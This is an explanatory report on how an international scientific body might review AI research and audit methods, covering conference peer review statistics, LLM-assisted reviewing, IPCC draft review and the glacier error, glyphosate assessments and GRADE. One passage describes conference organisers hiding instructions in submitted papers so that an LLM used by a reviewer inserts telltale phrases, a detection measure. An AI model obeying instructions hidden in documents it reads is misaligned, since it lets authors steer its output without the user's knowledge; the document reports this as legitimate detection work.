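# Peer review of AI research and audit methods by an international scientific assessment body

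## What would an international scientific body review?

A scientific assessment body gathers experts to judge and summarise the state of scientific knowledge for governments. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has two comparable efforts: the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in August 2025. Both summarise existing research. Such a body could in principle also organise the review of important AI research and check whether methods for auditing AI systems work.

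Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace the model to the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, founded in 1955, before the IPCC. That committee evaluates sources of radiation, exposures and health effects but sets no standards. Other organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings to write their own standards. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation of science from regulation with preserving trust in the committee through periods of geopolitical tension, and later bodies copied it.

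### The terms

An assessment body's main product is an assessment report, which describes what is known, how certain it is, and where experts disagree. In draft review, outside experts, governments or others examine drafts of that report. A ministry might object, for example, that a summary overstates the findings of the chapter it is based on. In peer review, experts examine a research study before anyone publishes or relies on it. A conference might send a paper on a new safety test to three researchers, who ask for a missing experiment. Researchers post many AI papers publicly as preprints before peer review or without it. A company's researchers may post one on the day the company releases a model.

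An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as a set of chemistry questions with a marking scheme. An audit is a broader, structured examination of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria, such as checking a hiring program against a city's rule on bias. Audits often use evaluations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, which consist of evaluations and red teaming, from audits of a developer's security and governance. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The audit method is the procedure the auditor follows, including the choice of tests, the access to the system and the threshold for a pass.

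### Three places for a mistake

Suppose a company announces that its new model gives no useful help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. Its researchers ask the model several hundred laboratory questions, record a low score and post a preprint. An outside auditor repeats the test using the usual procedure and gets the same score. A year later, an assessment body cites both results in a report to governments.

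The research may be faulty. For example, the researchers may have tested an earlier version of the model than the one the company sold, or a bug in the scoring program may have marked correct answers as wrong. A peer reviewer with access to the data and code has a fair chance of finding either problem.

Even if nobody makes a mistake, a claim can be false because the audit method may not measure what matters. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the prompts in an evaluation can shift a system's results significantly, so a procedure with one fixed wording may miss abilities that a persistent user would find. They also relay an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology takes much less than guiding a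 novice to a weapon. Failing the test is reassuring only if the test drew out what the model can really do. Righetti would start from evidence that would settle the matter, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and work backwards to a practical test. Repeating an audit does not correct a flawed procedure, because an auditor who follows it faithfully will reproduce the flaw, and the agreement between auditor and company will look like confirmation.

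The report is the last place an error can enter. It has to condense its sources, and "this model scored low on this test in March" can become "current models do not assist with biological weapons". A good draft reviewer compares the sentence with the paper it cites and objects. But this check won't catch an error in the paper itself if the report summarizes the paper accurately.

There are three things to review: a piece of research, an audit method, and the assessment body's own report. Success in reviewing one is weak evidence of success with the others. A bad study misleads the people who rely on it, but a bad audit method misleads everyone who relies on any audit that uses it. Peer reviewers and draft reviewers mostly read, but to learn whether an audit method works, somebody has to run it and see whether it finds what it should.

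Even a good method supports only a limited claim. In a 2024 statement cited by Scholefield and colleagues, the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models, said that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. The company in the example should therefore claim safety only in one respect and under stated conditions, and an assessment report should include those conditions when it repeats the claim.

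### Where the proposal came from

The idea of an IPCC for AI entered diplomacy in 2018, when Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would have produced reports and assessments at its members' request, shared research results and looked for gaps in existing work. The mandate did not include reviewing research or examining audits. The initiative later became the Global Partnership on AI, according to *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a survey of 49 proposals for new international institutions.

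Miailhe (2018), an early supporter, wanted the new panel to scrutinise "grey literature" (work outside peer-reviewed journals) better than the IPCC does. In AI, Miailhe wrote in *AI & Global Governance*, this category includes both legitimate reports by national academies and articles with little scientific merit. The demand concerned what the panel should cite, and Miailhe did not suggest that the panel organise peer review for the field.

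Proposals multiplied in 2023, after ChatGPT made the technology famous. Joseph Bak-Coleman, James Mickens and Zeynep Tufekci called for an intergovernmental panel on information technologies generally. In a passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (2023), they wrote that such a panel could motivate regulators to bring about more "transparency, accountability and auditing". Mulgan and Siddarth described a Global AI Observatory with a database of incidents, a registry of important systems and an annual report. The observatory would ideally also set rules for giving outsiders the access to models that any serious audit needs, but its six areas of activity include neither peer review of studies nor testing of audit methods.

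*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, was the most systematic scheme of that year. It grouped the possible functions of international bodies into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. Audits and evaluations, classed under "monitor compliance", would fall to an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would also set standards. An AI Safety Project would research how to evaluate dangerous properties of models. This division follows the old rule of keeping science apart from enforcement. The Governance Organization would use audit methods and the Safety Project might invent them, but Ho and colleagues did not ask any institution to judge independently whether the methods in use are good enough.

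They saw a related difficulty for the Commission itself, which would have relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI to draw on. The IPCC assessment they used for comparison had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. They proposed that the Commission stimulate research through workshops, conferences and published research agendas. This would go beyond summarising research but would not include reviewing it.

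In October 2023 a group that included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, went further by proposing a body for "assessing and validating the scientific evidence" on AI capabilities and risks. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) says the body would also spread "validated research", advance new internationally recognised benchmarks, and help to produce measures where none existed, but would have no regulatory power. "Validating" is a stronger word than "synthesising", and a body that produces benchmarks has to consider whether they measure anything. The published summary does not explain how validation would work or who would do it.

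Two months later, the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), recommended as its first function a regular expert assessment "in a manner similar to the IPCC", perhaps every six months, with arrangements for access to companies' information. The report's detailed list of tasks fits that description loosely. Under "scientific assessment" it includes a public review of AI policies, which is not a review of science. Under "risk classification" it includes rating existing and upcoming models on a scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. Such ratings require some method of examining the models, but the list does not include checking that method.

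The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), an independent organisation of researchers who study threats to the world's information environment, took up this point after launching in May 2023 (IPIE, 2023). In its response, *AI Audits Key to Governance* (2024), the IPIE complained that audits "receive no mention" in the interim report although they are key to enforcing regulation. It wrote that many groups were developing audits without agreement on what to audit, who should do it or at what stage of a system's life. Government audits tended to focus on legal compliance, business audits on the company's risks, and civil society audits on benefit and harm to society. The IPIE offered its peer review process and its new scientific panel on audit standards as a contribution, and later published recommendations for a global audit framework (IPIE, 2025).

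Of these texts, the IPIE's reply comes closest to making one international scientific body responsible for both peer review and audit methods. But the peer review it describes is part of the IPIE's own reporting, and the work on audits concerns common standards more than testing whether a given method finds faults. The IPIE was also recommending itself, since it claimed to be already meeting the need for an IPCC-like body. Five months earlier, Suleyman and colleagues had linked validated research to better measurement, but they did not mention audits. The combined proposal therefore has no clear founding text, and its parts appear in separate documents that are mostly about other subjects.

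Not everyone wanted such a body. In *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, a writer for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, called it a bad idea and described the IPCC's reports as "supposedly authoritative". The United States government told the UN's advisers that new UN mechanisms would be premature without a clearer view of what existing agencies could not do. Maas and Villalobos report a more technical objection from the researcher Huw Roberts, who noted that almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the IPCC and that AI had nothing similar. Ho and colleagues themselves doubted whether a commission with broad political representation could build scientific consensus effectively, and thought that less formal advisory panels might cope better with the pace of change. If the science is immature, that is a reason to distrust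 an early consensus, but it may also be a reason to put more effort into checking individual studies and tests.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the field's main research conferences, build that consensus using the IPCC's process as a guide. NeurIPS already runs peer review on a large scale.

### What the UN Panel's mandate covers

The body that governments created has a narrower mandate than some earlier proposals envisaged. The UN General Assembly set out that mandate in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325), adopted on 26 August 2025. The body's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their task is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. The Panel is to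 produce one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report a year, and thematic briefs when it considers them necessary.

The resolution does not instruct the Panel to review primary research, test audit methods or audit any system. The words "audit", "evaluation" and "peer review" do not appear in it. "Reviewing" appears once, alongside "meeting" and "drafting", in a list of Panel activities that candidates must promise to take part in. The Assembly also did not require an outside review of the Panel's drafts. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel states that the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

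The Panel's mandate to analyse existing research could be read to include criticising its methods as well as restating its results. The Panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, so it could publish a thematic brief on how well the existing literature supports a particular kind of audit. The mandate is much harder to read as covering peer review of new papers, experiments on audit methods, or the inspection of a company's model. The funding arrangements also suggest this narrower role, since the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions.

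The case for separating science from enforcement is strong when the task is auditing individual products, but weaker when it is testing audit methods. An international panel that audited products would be judging particular companies, and it would soon look like a regulator, which the UN has promised it will not be. A panel that tested audit methods could report how often a method misses a known fault and leave regulators to decide what to require, much as the radiation committee leaves standards to others.

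A synthesis of research depends on what others have already checked. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that scientific rigour requires international AI assessments to emphasise peer-reviewed work, but that this excludes the most current information, which the leading companies hold. A panel that may only synthesise has to choose between older evidence that reviewers have examined and newer evidence that perhaps nobody outside the company has examined. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at a high-level review in 2027.

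## How reliable is the peer review of AI research today?

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the field often rates these conferences as highly as journals, or higher. Three of the largest conferences are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). An assessment body that prefers peer-reviewed evidence on AI therefore relies mostly on the volunteers who review for such conferences.

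### From preprint to decision

Authors often post a paper first as a preprint, typically on the server arXiv, where volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not review them. They then send an anonymous version to a conference. The NeurIPS conference's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) allows up to nine pages of main text, followed by appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. Authors may also attach code and data.

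Reviewers bid for papers they would like to read, and the conference assigns papers to people who have not recently shared an employer or a publication with the authors. About three reviewers read each paper. They describe its strengths and weaknesses, ask the authors questions, give the paper an overall score from 1 to 6, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then tells the authors which points could change the outcome. The authors can answer each review and report new results, but they cannot revise the paper at this stage. After the reviewers discuss the paper, the area chair and a more senior colleague decide whether to accept it.

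Area chairs have a great deal of power. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the organisers accepted papers that an area chair defended against the reviewers, and rejected some highly rated papers because an area chair found a serious problem late in the process. The rejected papers' authors had no chance to reply, since another round would have added weeks to the schedule.

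### What reviewers check

Reviewers judge whether the reported evidence supports the claims, whether the work is new and important, and whether the paper is clear. They do this largely by reading. The NeurIPS handbook does not require them to open the supplementary material, and no step in the process requires anyone to run the submitted code. The handbook advises anyone who does run it to use an isolated environment, because the conference has not vetted it. Reviewers can rate themselves "fairly confident", 3 on a scale of 5, without having carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

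Reviewers also have little time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) allows two hours for a proper review. That is enough to notice a missing comparison, but rarely enough to repeat an experiment that took weeks of computing. Kim and colleagues cite a test at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a submission. One such test can't establish a general detection rate, but it weakens the case for treating acceptance as proof of correctness.

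In the earlier example, a company's scoring program marks correct answers about biology as wrong. Conference reviewers would see a sensible description of the test and a low score. They would find the bug only if the company had attached the code and one of them chose to examine it. Reviewers at NeurIPS would also not see a funding statement, because the conference collects those after acceptance.

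### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 43 of them (25.9%). Most of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compares this with chance. If each committee had accepted 23.5% of papers at random, it would on average have accepted 23.5% of the papers the other accepted.

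NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with about 35% if decisions had been random. The second committee again rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. The conference was much larger than it had been seven years earlier, but its decisions were not measurably less consistent. The committees agreed even less on which papers deserved special prominence. Each chose between 25 and 29, and only three papers appeared on both lists.

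Discussion among reviewers barely increased agreement between the committees. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Discussion may lead reviewers on one committee to a shared view of a paper while another committee settles on a different view.

Both experiments measured how consistently committees judged papers. Two committees can both accept a paper whose central result is wrong, so the error rate for scientific claims could be higher or lower than these figures.

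### Is it getting worse?

Newer estimates come from the scores that conferences publish. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, an independent reviewer agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, followed one conference over five years. They used first-round scores to estimate how closely two reviews of the same paper correlate, then simulated a conference with that much noise. Each simulation accepted the top 32% of papers by average score.

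| ICLR year | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that a second panel would accept | Papers in the top tenth that the conference rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47.0% | 25% |

The last two columns are model estimates, and "top tenth" means the papers that would rank highest over many independent reviews, not necessarily the most accurate ones. The 2026 and 2027 scores were recorded before the review process ended. This kind of estimate has some support, though. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used ICLR's record to simulate two committees, and with three reviewers per paper, their rate of disagreement matched the rate NeurIPS measured in 2021.

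There is only weak evidence that careless reviewing has made acceptance decisions less reliable. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline* (2026) measured how substantial, specific and well-grounded reviews were at several computer science conferences and found no consistent decline in the median. Arbuzov and colleagues likewise found that ICLR reviewers disagreed about individual papers no more in 2025 than in 2023. However, more papers had scores near the acceptance threshold, and the share of ratings that marked a clear accept fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, so ordinary differences of opinion decided more cases.

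In the model, two changes at ICLR account for most of the sharp drop in 2027. The conference moved from six rating levels to four, and by early November each paper had about three reviews, down from about four. So even if reviewers are as diligent as before, an outsider can learn less from their combined verdict.

### The volume of papers

Arbuzov and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of ICLR 2027 reviews amounts to 188 working years of researchers' time, assuming three hours a review.

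Conferences have recruited more reviewers. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), the number of ICLR reviewers doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 8,950 to 18,325, while submissions rose by 60%. Area chairs were harder to find, and the number of submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) records that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026, or about four each. But the NeurIPS organisers warned in 2025 that recruiting on this scale made it more likely that reviewers and area chairs would be less experienced, and that new topics had grown faster than the pool of people qualified to judge them.

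According to Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026), researchers called ICLR's rejections unfair in November 2026, and the organisers replied that they had to cull some submissions because of an influx of poorly written AI-generated work. Audit research has its own smaller venue, FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. It is growing more slowly, from 812 submissions in 2025 to 985 in 2026, and in 2026 it added a step that lets authors revise and resubmit a paper (FAccT, 2026).

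The number of preprints has grown as well. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) puts arXiv's total for September 2026 at 40,363 papers, almost double the 20,569 of September 2024. These cover physics, mathematics and other fields as well as AI. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it works out how to handle authors who use AI tools. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large teams can take turns uploading, because the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv still received about 42,000 papers in October.

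### Reviews written with AI

Many reviewers now use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. ICML 2026 had two policies, one that banned reviewers from using LLMs at all and another that let them use LLMs to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the work.

Kim and colleagues ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified 37.0% of reviews as human-written for papers under the looser policy and 52.2% for papers under the ban, so nearly half of the reviews that should have involved no LLM showed signs of one.

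Other methods gave much lower figures. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers that made an LLM insert particular phrases into its output, which caught about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews. ICML then rejected 497 submissions by reviewers who had broken the rule. Each method has a known weakness. Detection programs often flag human text that an LLM has only polished, the survey excluded people who had been caught, and the hidden instructions worked only if a reviewer uploaded the paper. The true share probably lies between the survey's figure and Pangram's.

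The effect on decisions seems to have been small. The organisers moved a random tenth of the papers from the looser policy to the ban, and accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were almost identical. But reviewers in both groups used LLMs, so the trial cannot show what would happen if nobody did. It also did not measure whether the reviews were correct.

For an assessor, the larger worry may be that reviews are not independent. Three reviews count as three opinions only if three people formed them, and reviewers who consult the same model may miss the same problems.

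### Evidence that no conference reviews

Some of the evidence that matters most to governments is never peer reviewed. When a leading company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests for dangerous behaviour and the safeguards. Companies also publish safety frameworks and risk reports. For a new model, these documents are often the only detailed evidence available. Outside organisations sometimes test a model before release at the company's invitation, but these tests do not check everything the company writes about the model.

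Conference review would suit these documents badly. A system card can't be anonymous, since it describes a named product, and it usually runs far beyond nine pages. ICML 2026 took from 28 January to 30 April to reach its decisions, while a company publishes its system card at about the same time as the model. NeurIPS also expects enough information for others to reproduce a result, but a company may have good reason to keep its test questions about biological weapons secret.

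Companies send some of their research to conferences, where it faces the same reviewers as everyone else's. But companies choose what to submit, so they can put a favourable study through peer review and report a less favourable result only in a system card, or leave it unpublished. The conferences also have close ties to the industry. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* points to the industry's large presence among NeurIPS attendees, its place in the conference's leadership and the conference's heavy dependence on its money.

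Reports by government institutes, civil society groups and independent testers may also appear without peer review. The International AI Safety Report allows unreviewed work and leaves its authors to judge the quality of each source.

### What acceptance tells an assessor

Acceptance at a good conference is some evidence of a paper's quality. In the simulation of ICLR 2027, 78% of accepted papers came from the half of the pool that many independent reviewers would rank higher. Arbuzov and colleagues' model of NeurIPS is more favourable, with a 5% chance of acceptance for a paper from the bottom half and a 98% chance for one from the top 0.5%. So review filters out much weak work, but it is least reliable for the many papers near the acceptance threshold.

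Peer review alone is not enough reason to rely on a result, partly because reviewers score originality and significance as well as accuracy. The NeurIPS handbook gives "well-known results" as an example of grounds for the lowest score. A careful study that confirms an earlier finding may therefore struggle to be accepted, although an assessor would want that confirmation. If reviewers share a mistaken assumption about how to test a model, their agreement will not reveal the mistake.

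A paper can be good without being accepted. Based on the ICLR 2027 figures, about 37% of rejected papers belong to the better half of the pool. Authors also withdrew a quarter of the papers reviewed for ICLR 2025 before any decision, and by the model's estimate roughly 256 of those were in the top quarter by quality. An unreviewed report with open data and results that another laboratory has replicated can be a better basis for policy than an accepted paper whose code nobody has run.

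A paper's reviews can be more useful than the decision to accept or reject it. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, along with the authors' replies. An assessor who wants to cite the company's biology test could see whether any reviewer asked how the scoring worked, and what the company answered. If every reviewer gave a confidence score of 3, none claimed to have checked the details.

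## How do established assessment bodies review evidence and drafts?

The IPCC has an especially elaborate procedure for evaluating published research and having outsiders review its drafts. It also had a famous failure that investigators could trace comment by comment.

### From outline to approved summary

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, at which experts draft an outline. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the IPCC's elected leadership) nominate the participants. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Political argument starts at this stage, and *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes opposition to terms such as "fossil fuel", partly because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.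 The outline still leaves authors much freedom in how they treat each topic.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for the IPCC's three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and mitigation. The leaders of each group choose its authors, aiming for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and sexes, and a mix of first-time and returning authors.

The authors write a first draft, which outside experts normally have eight weeks to review. Anyone can register as a reviewer by declaring their own expertise, so the IPCC (2024) warns that having reviewed a draft is not a qualification. The authors then write a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read. Experts and governments review both at the same time, for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments. After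 the authors revise again, governments comment in writing on the summary alone.

Finally, government delegates meet to approve the summary line by line. Governments only "accept" the full report, which means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each sentence. The lead authors remain responsible for their chapters. After acceptance, authors may still change a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, but they must list the changes in writing.

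### Review editors and the public record

Each chapter has two to four review editors, normally including one of the working group's leaders and an independent expert. They may not write or review the material they oversee. They help find reviewers, make sure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment, and advise on controversial points. They must also ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific disagreement that remains, and submit a written report to the governments. They cannot dictate the text, because lead authors have the final say on their chapters, as the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) notes.

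IPCC authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts. Reviewers may not quote or circulate the drafts until the report is final, when the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies. For its sixth assessment, the latest complete cycle, the IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments.

| Report | First draft | Second draft | Final government review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
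| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Impacts | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
| Mitigation | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis | none | 6,841 | none | 6,841 |

The synthesis report, which combines the other three, goes through only one round of review, by experts and governments together.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC's fourth assessment stated a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF for this claim. *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* (Vaughan, 2010) reports that the magazine New Scientist later traced the claim to a 1999 interview with a scientist.

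The chapter on Asia, where the claim appeared, received 1,553 comments over two drafts. In 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures, and its committee examined what reviewers had written about the glaciers. Six experts had read the section in the first draft, and none had criticised it. Two of the 12 expert comments on the second draft challenged the claim. David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University noticed that one sentence said the glaciers would disappear by 2035, while the next said they would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The authors changed nothing and recorded that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region, and suggested papers to consult. The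 authors replied that they could not get the papers and would consider them for the final version. An IPCC staff member also pointed out that the section had only one reference.

The Indian government had more success with the draft summary, where it called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. The authors removed and reworded the text there, but the claim remained in the chapter and in a longer technical summary. The IPCC (2010) located it there in January 2010, when it admitted that the date was "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

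More reviewers would probably not have prevented this, since reviewers had already found the contradiction, the missing references and contrary evidence. The authors did not act on these comments, and the review editors did not make them. This is a reason for an AI assessment body to worry less about the number of reviewers than about who follows up on their comments.

The mistake was also a small part of a 938-page volume. In a separate review of the fourth assessment, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found problems in the volume on impacts but concluded that the assessment's key findings still held.

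### What the IPCC changed

The InterAcademy Council judged the IPCC's process successful overall and recommended stronger enforcement of its existing rules. It said review editors should use their full authority and summarise the most important comments for the authors. Authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and ignore purely editorial ones. The Council also wanted authors to document that they had considered the full range of scientific views, and governments to submit written objections to a summary before the approval meeting.

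The Council also saw a deeper weakness. The scientists in charge of a report choose its review editors, so the review is not truly independent. The Council suggested having a small separate group of experts or an outside scientific organisation oversee the review, but it was unsure which organisation had the legitimacy and capacity for such a large task.

The IPCC revised its review procedures at a meeting in Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011). The amended rules require a round of written government comments before the approval session. They also bar blogs, social media and broadcasts as sources, and require each chapter team to check the quality of every source it uses. But working group leaders still select the review editors, and authors still answer every comment. Although the Council had also asked the IPCC to flag unpublished and unreviewed sources, the revised rules place them in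 the ordinary list of references.

The IPCC also made only some of the proposed management changes. It created an executive committee to act between meetings but declined to elect an executive director. The Council had proposed three independent members for the committee, including people from outside climate science. Scientific American's *Major Reform Set for Intergovernmental Climate Panel to Restore Public Trust* lists 13 committee members, all of them IPCC officials.

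The IPCC also lacked a settled way to correct a published report. Its officials could begin the definitive correction of the glacier passage only after governments approved a correction procedure in October 2010, according to BBC News' *Climate panel agrees 'milestone' reforms, defers others*. Governments adopted a full protocol the following May. Anyone can now report an alleged error to the secretariat. The current leaders of the working group decide whether to pursue it, and they consult the original authors. If the authors deny the error, a small review group looks at the text. If the two sides still cannot agree, the chair appoints at least three experts who worked on neither the disputed assessment nor the current one. If the authors accept the error but there is no agreement on a correction, the IPCC can post a "contested erratum" that describes the dispute.

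### Which evidence counts?

The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed work but also accepts reports by governments, companies and research institutes. In its third assessment, journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science, 59% of those on impacts and only 36% of those on mitigation. The InterAcademy Council defended the use of other sources because some subjects depend on them, as energy does on industry data. But it objected that authors often failed to check or label such material.

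Other bodies set different limits for their reviews, and the case of the weedkiller glyphosate shows how much those limits can matter. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016, a joint expert meeting on pesticide residues, run by the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

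The two groups had asked different questions. IARC assesses hazard, which means whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances. Its categories rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, so processed meat is in the top category with tobacco smoke. The pesticide meeting assesses risk, which depends on how much of the substance people consume. A chemical could cause cancer at high doses and still pose very little risk at the levels found in food, so the two conclusions do not contradict each other.

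IARC and the pesticide meeting also used different evidence. IARC relies on publicly available studies, while the pesticide meeting also uses unpublished studies that manufacturers commission when they seek approval for a product. IARC's experts found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, sufficient evidence that it does so in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that it could damage DNA. The pesticide meeting found no sign of cancer in rats, could not rule it out in mice at very high doses, and saw no genetic damage in mammals that had swallowed glyphosate.

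These two verdicts differed in both the question and the evidence, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of one from that of the other. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority considered hazard, as IARC had, but with access to the manufacturers' studies, and found that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. The choice between hazard and risk therefore cannot explain its disagreement with IARC. The additional studies may explain part of it, but the two assessments also differed in other ways. The European authority assessed glyphosate itself, while IARC also considered studies of commercial products that contain other ingredients, and the two groups weighed the evidence of tumours in animals differently.

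Supporters of using company studies point out that these studies follow standard test protocols and often give regulators more detailed data than a journal article would. Critics reply that the companies have a stake in the result and that outside scientists cannot check unpublished studies. The European Union has tried to address both arguments by requiring its food safety authority, since 2021, to publish the studies that companies submit, except for parts the authority accepts as confidential.

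An AI assessment body faces the same choice about developer evidence, the results that companies publish or share about their own systems. Excluding these results would leave out the newest evidence, but if the body accepts them in confidence, readers have to trust its judgement of documents they haven't seen. The body also needs to state its question precisely. "Can this model give dangerous advice about biology?" is about hazard, while "How much does it raise the chance of an attack, given who uses it and with what safeguards?" is about risk. Two careful panels could answer "yes" to the first and "very little" to the second.

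### Rating a whole body of studies

Medicine uses a method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to decide how much confidence a set of studies deserves when taken together. It sorts evidence into four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* cites GRADE as an example of a more mature way to judge evidence for policy than AI has.

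Assessors using GRADE rate the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome, such as deaths or side effects. Randomised trials normally start at high certainty and observational studies at low. Assessors lower the rating if the studies are badly designed, contradict one another, give imprecise results, or address a somewhat different question from the one at issue, or if researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose. They judge the strength of a recommendation separately from certainty, since a doctor may have good reason to act on weak evidence when the treatment is safe and the illness grave.

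Suppose twenty studies find that a model answers questions about dangerous biology well. If the policy question is whether the model helps a novice make a weapon, all twenty studies are indirect evidence, and adding more like them would not change that. The kind of randomised trial that Righetti would start from is more direct, though it might be too small to give a precise answer. Peer reviewers who assess the twenty papers one at a time could easily miss that the evidence is indirect, because each paper may be sound on its own terms.

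Critics of GRADE say that it undervalues observational evidence in fields where trials are impractical or unethical. Assessors also have to use judgement at each step, so two teams may rate the same evidence differently. Defenders answer that the method makes those judgements explicit, so readers can see where the teams disagreed. IPCC authors similarly attach calibrated language to a finding according to how much evidence there is and how far it agrees.

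### Slow, overloaded and political

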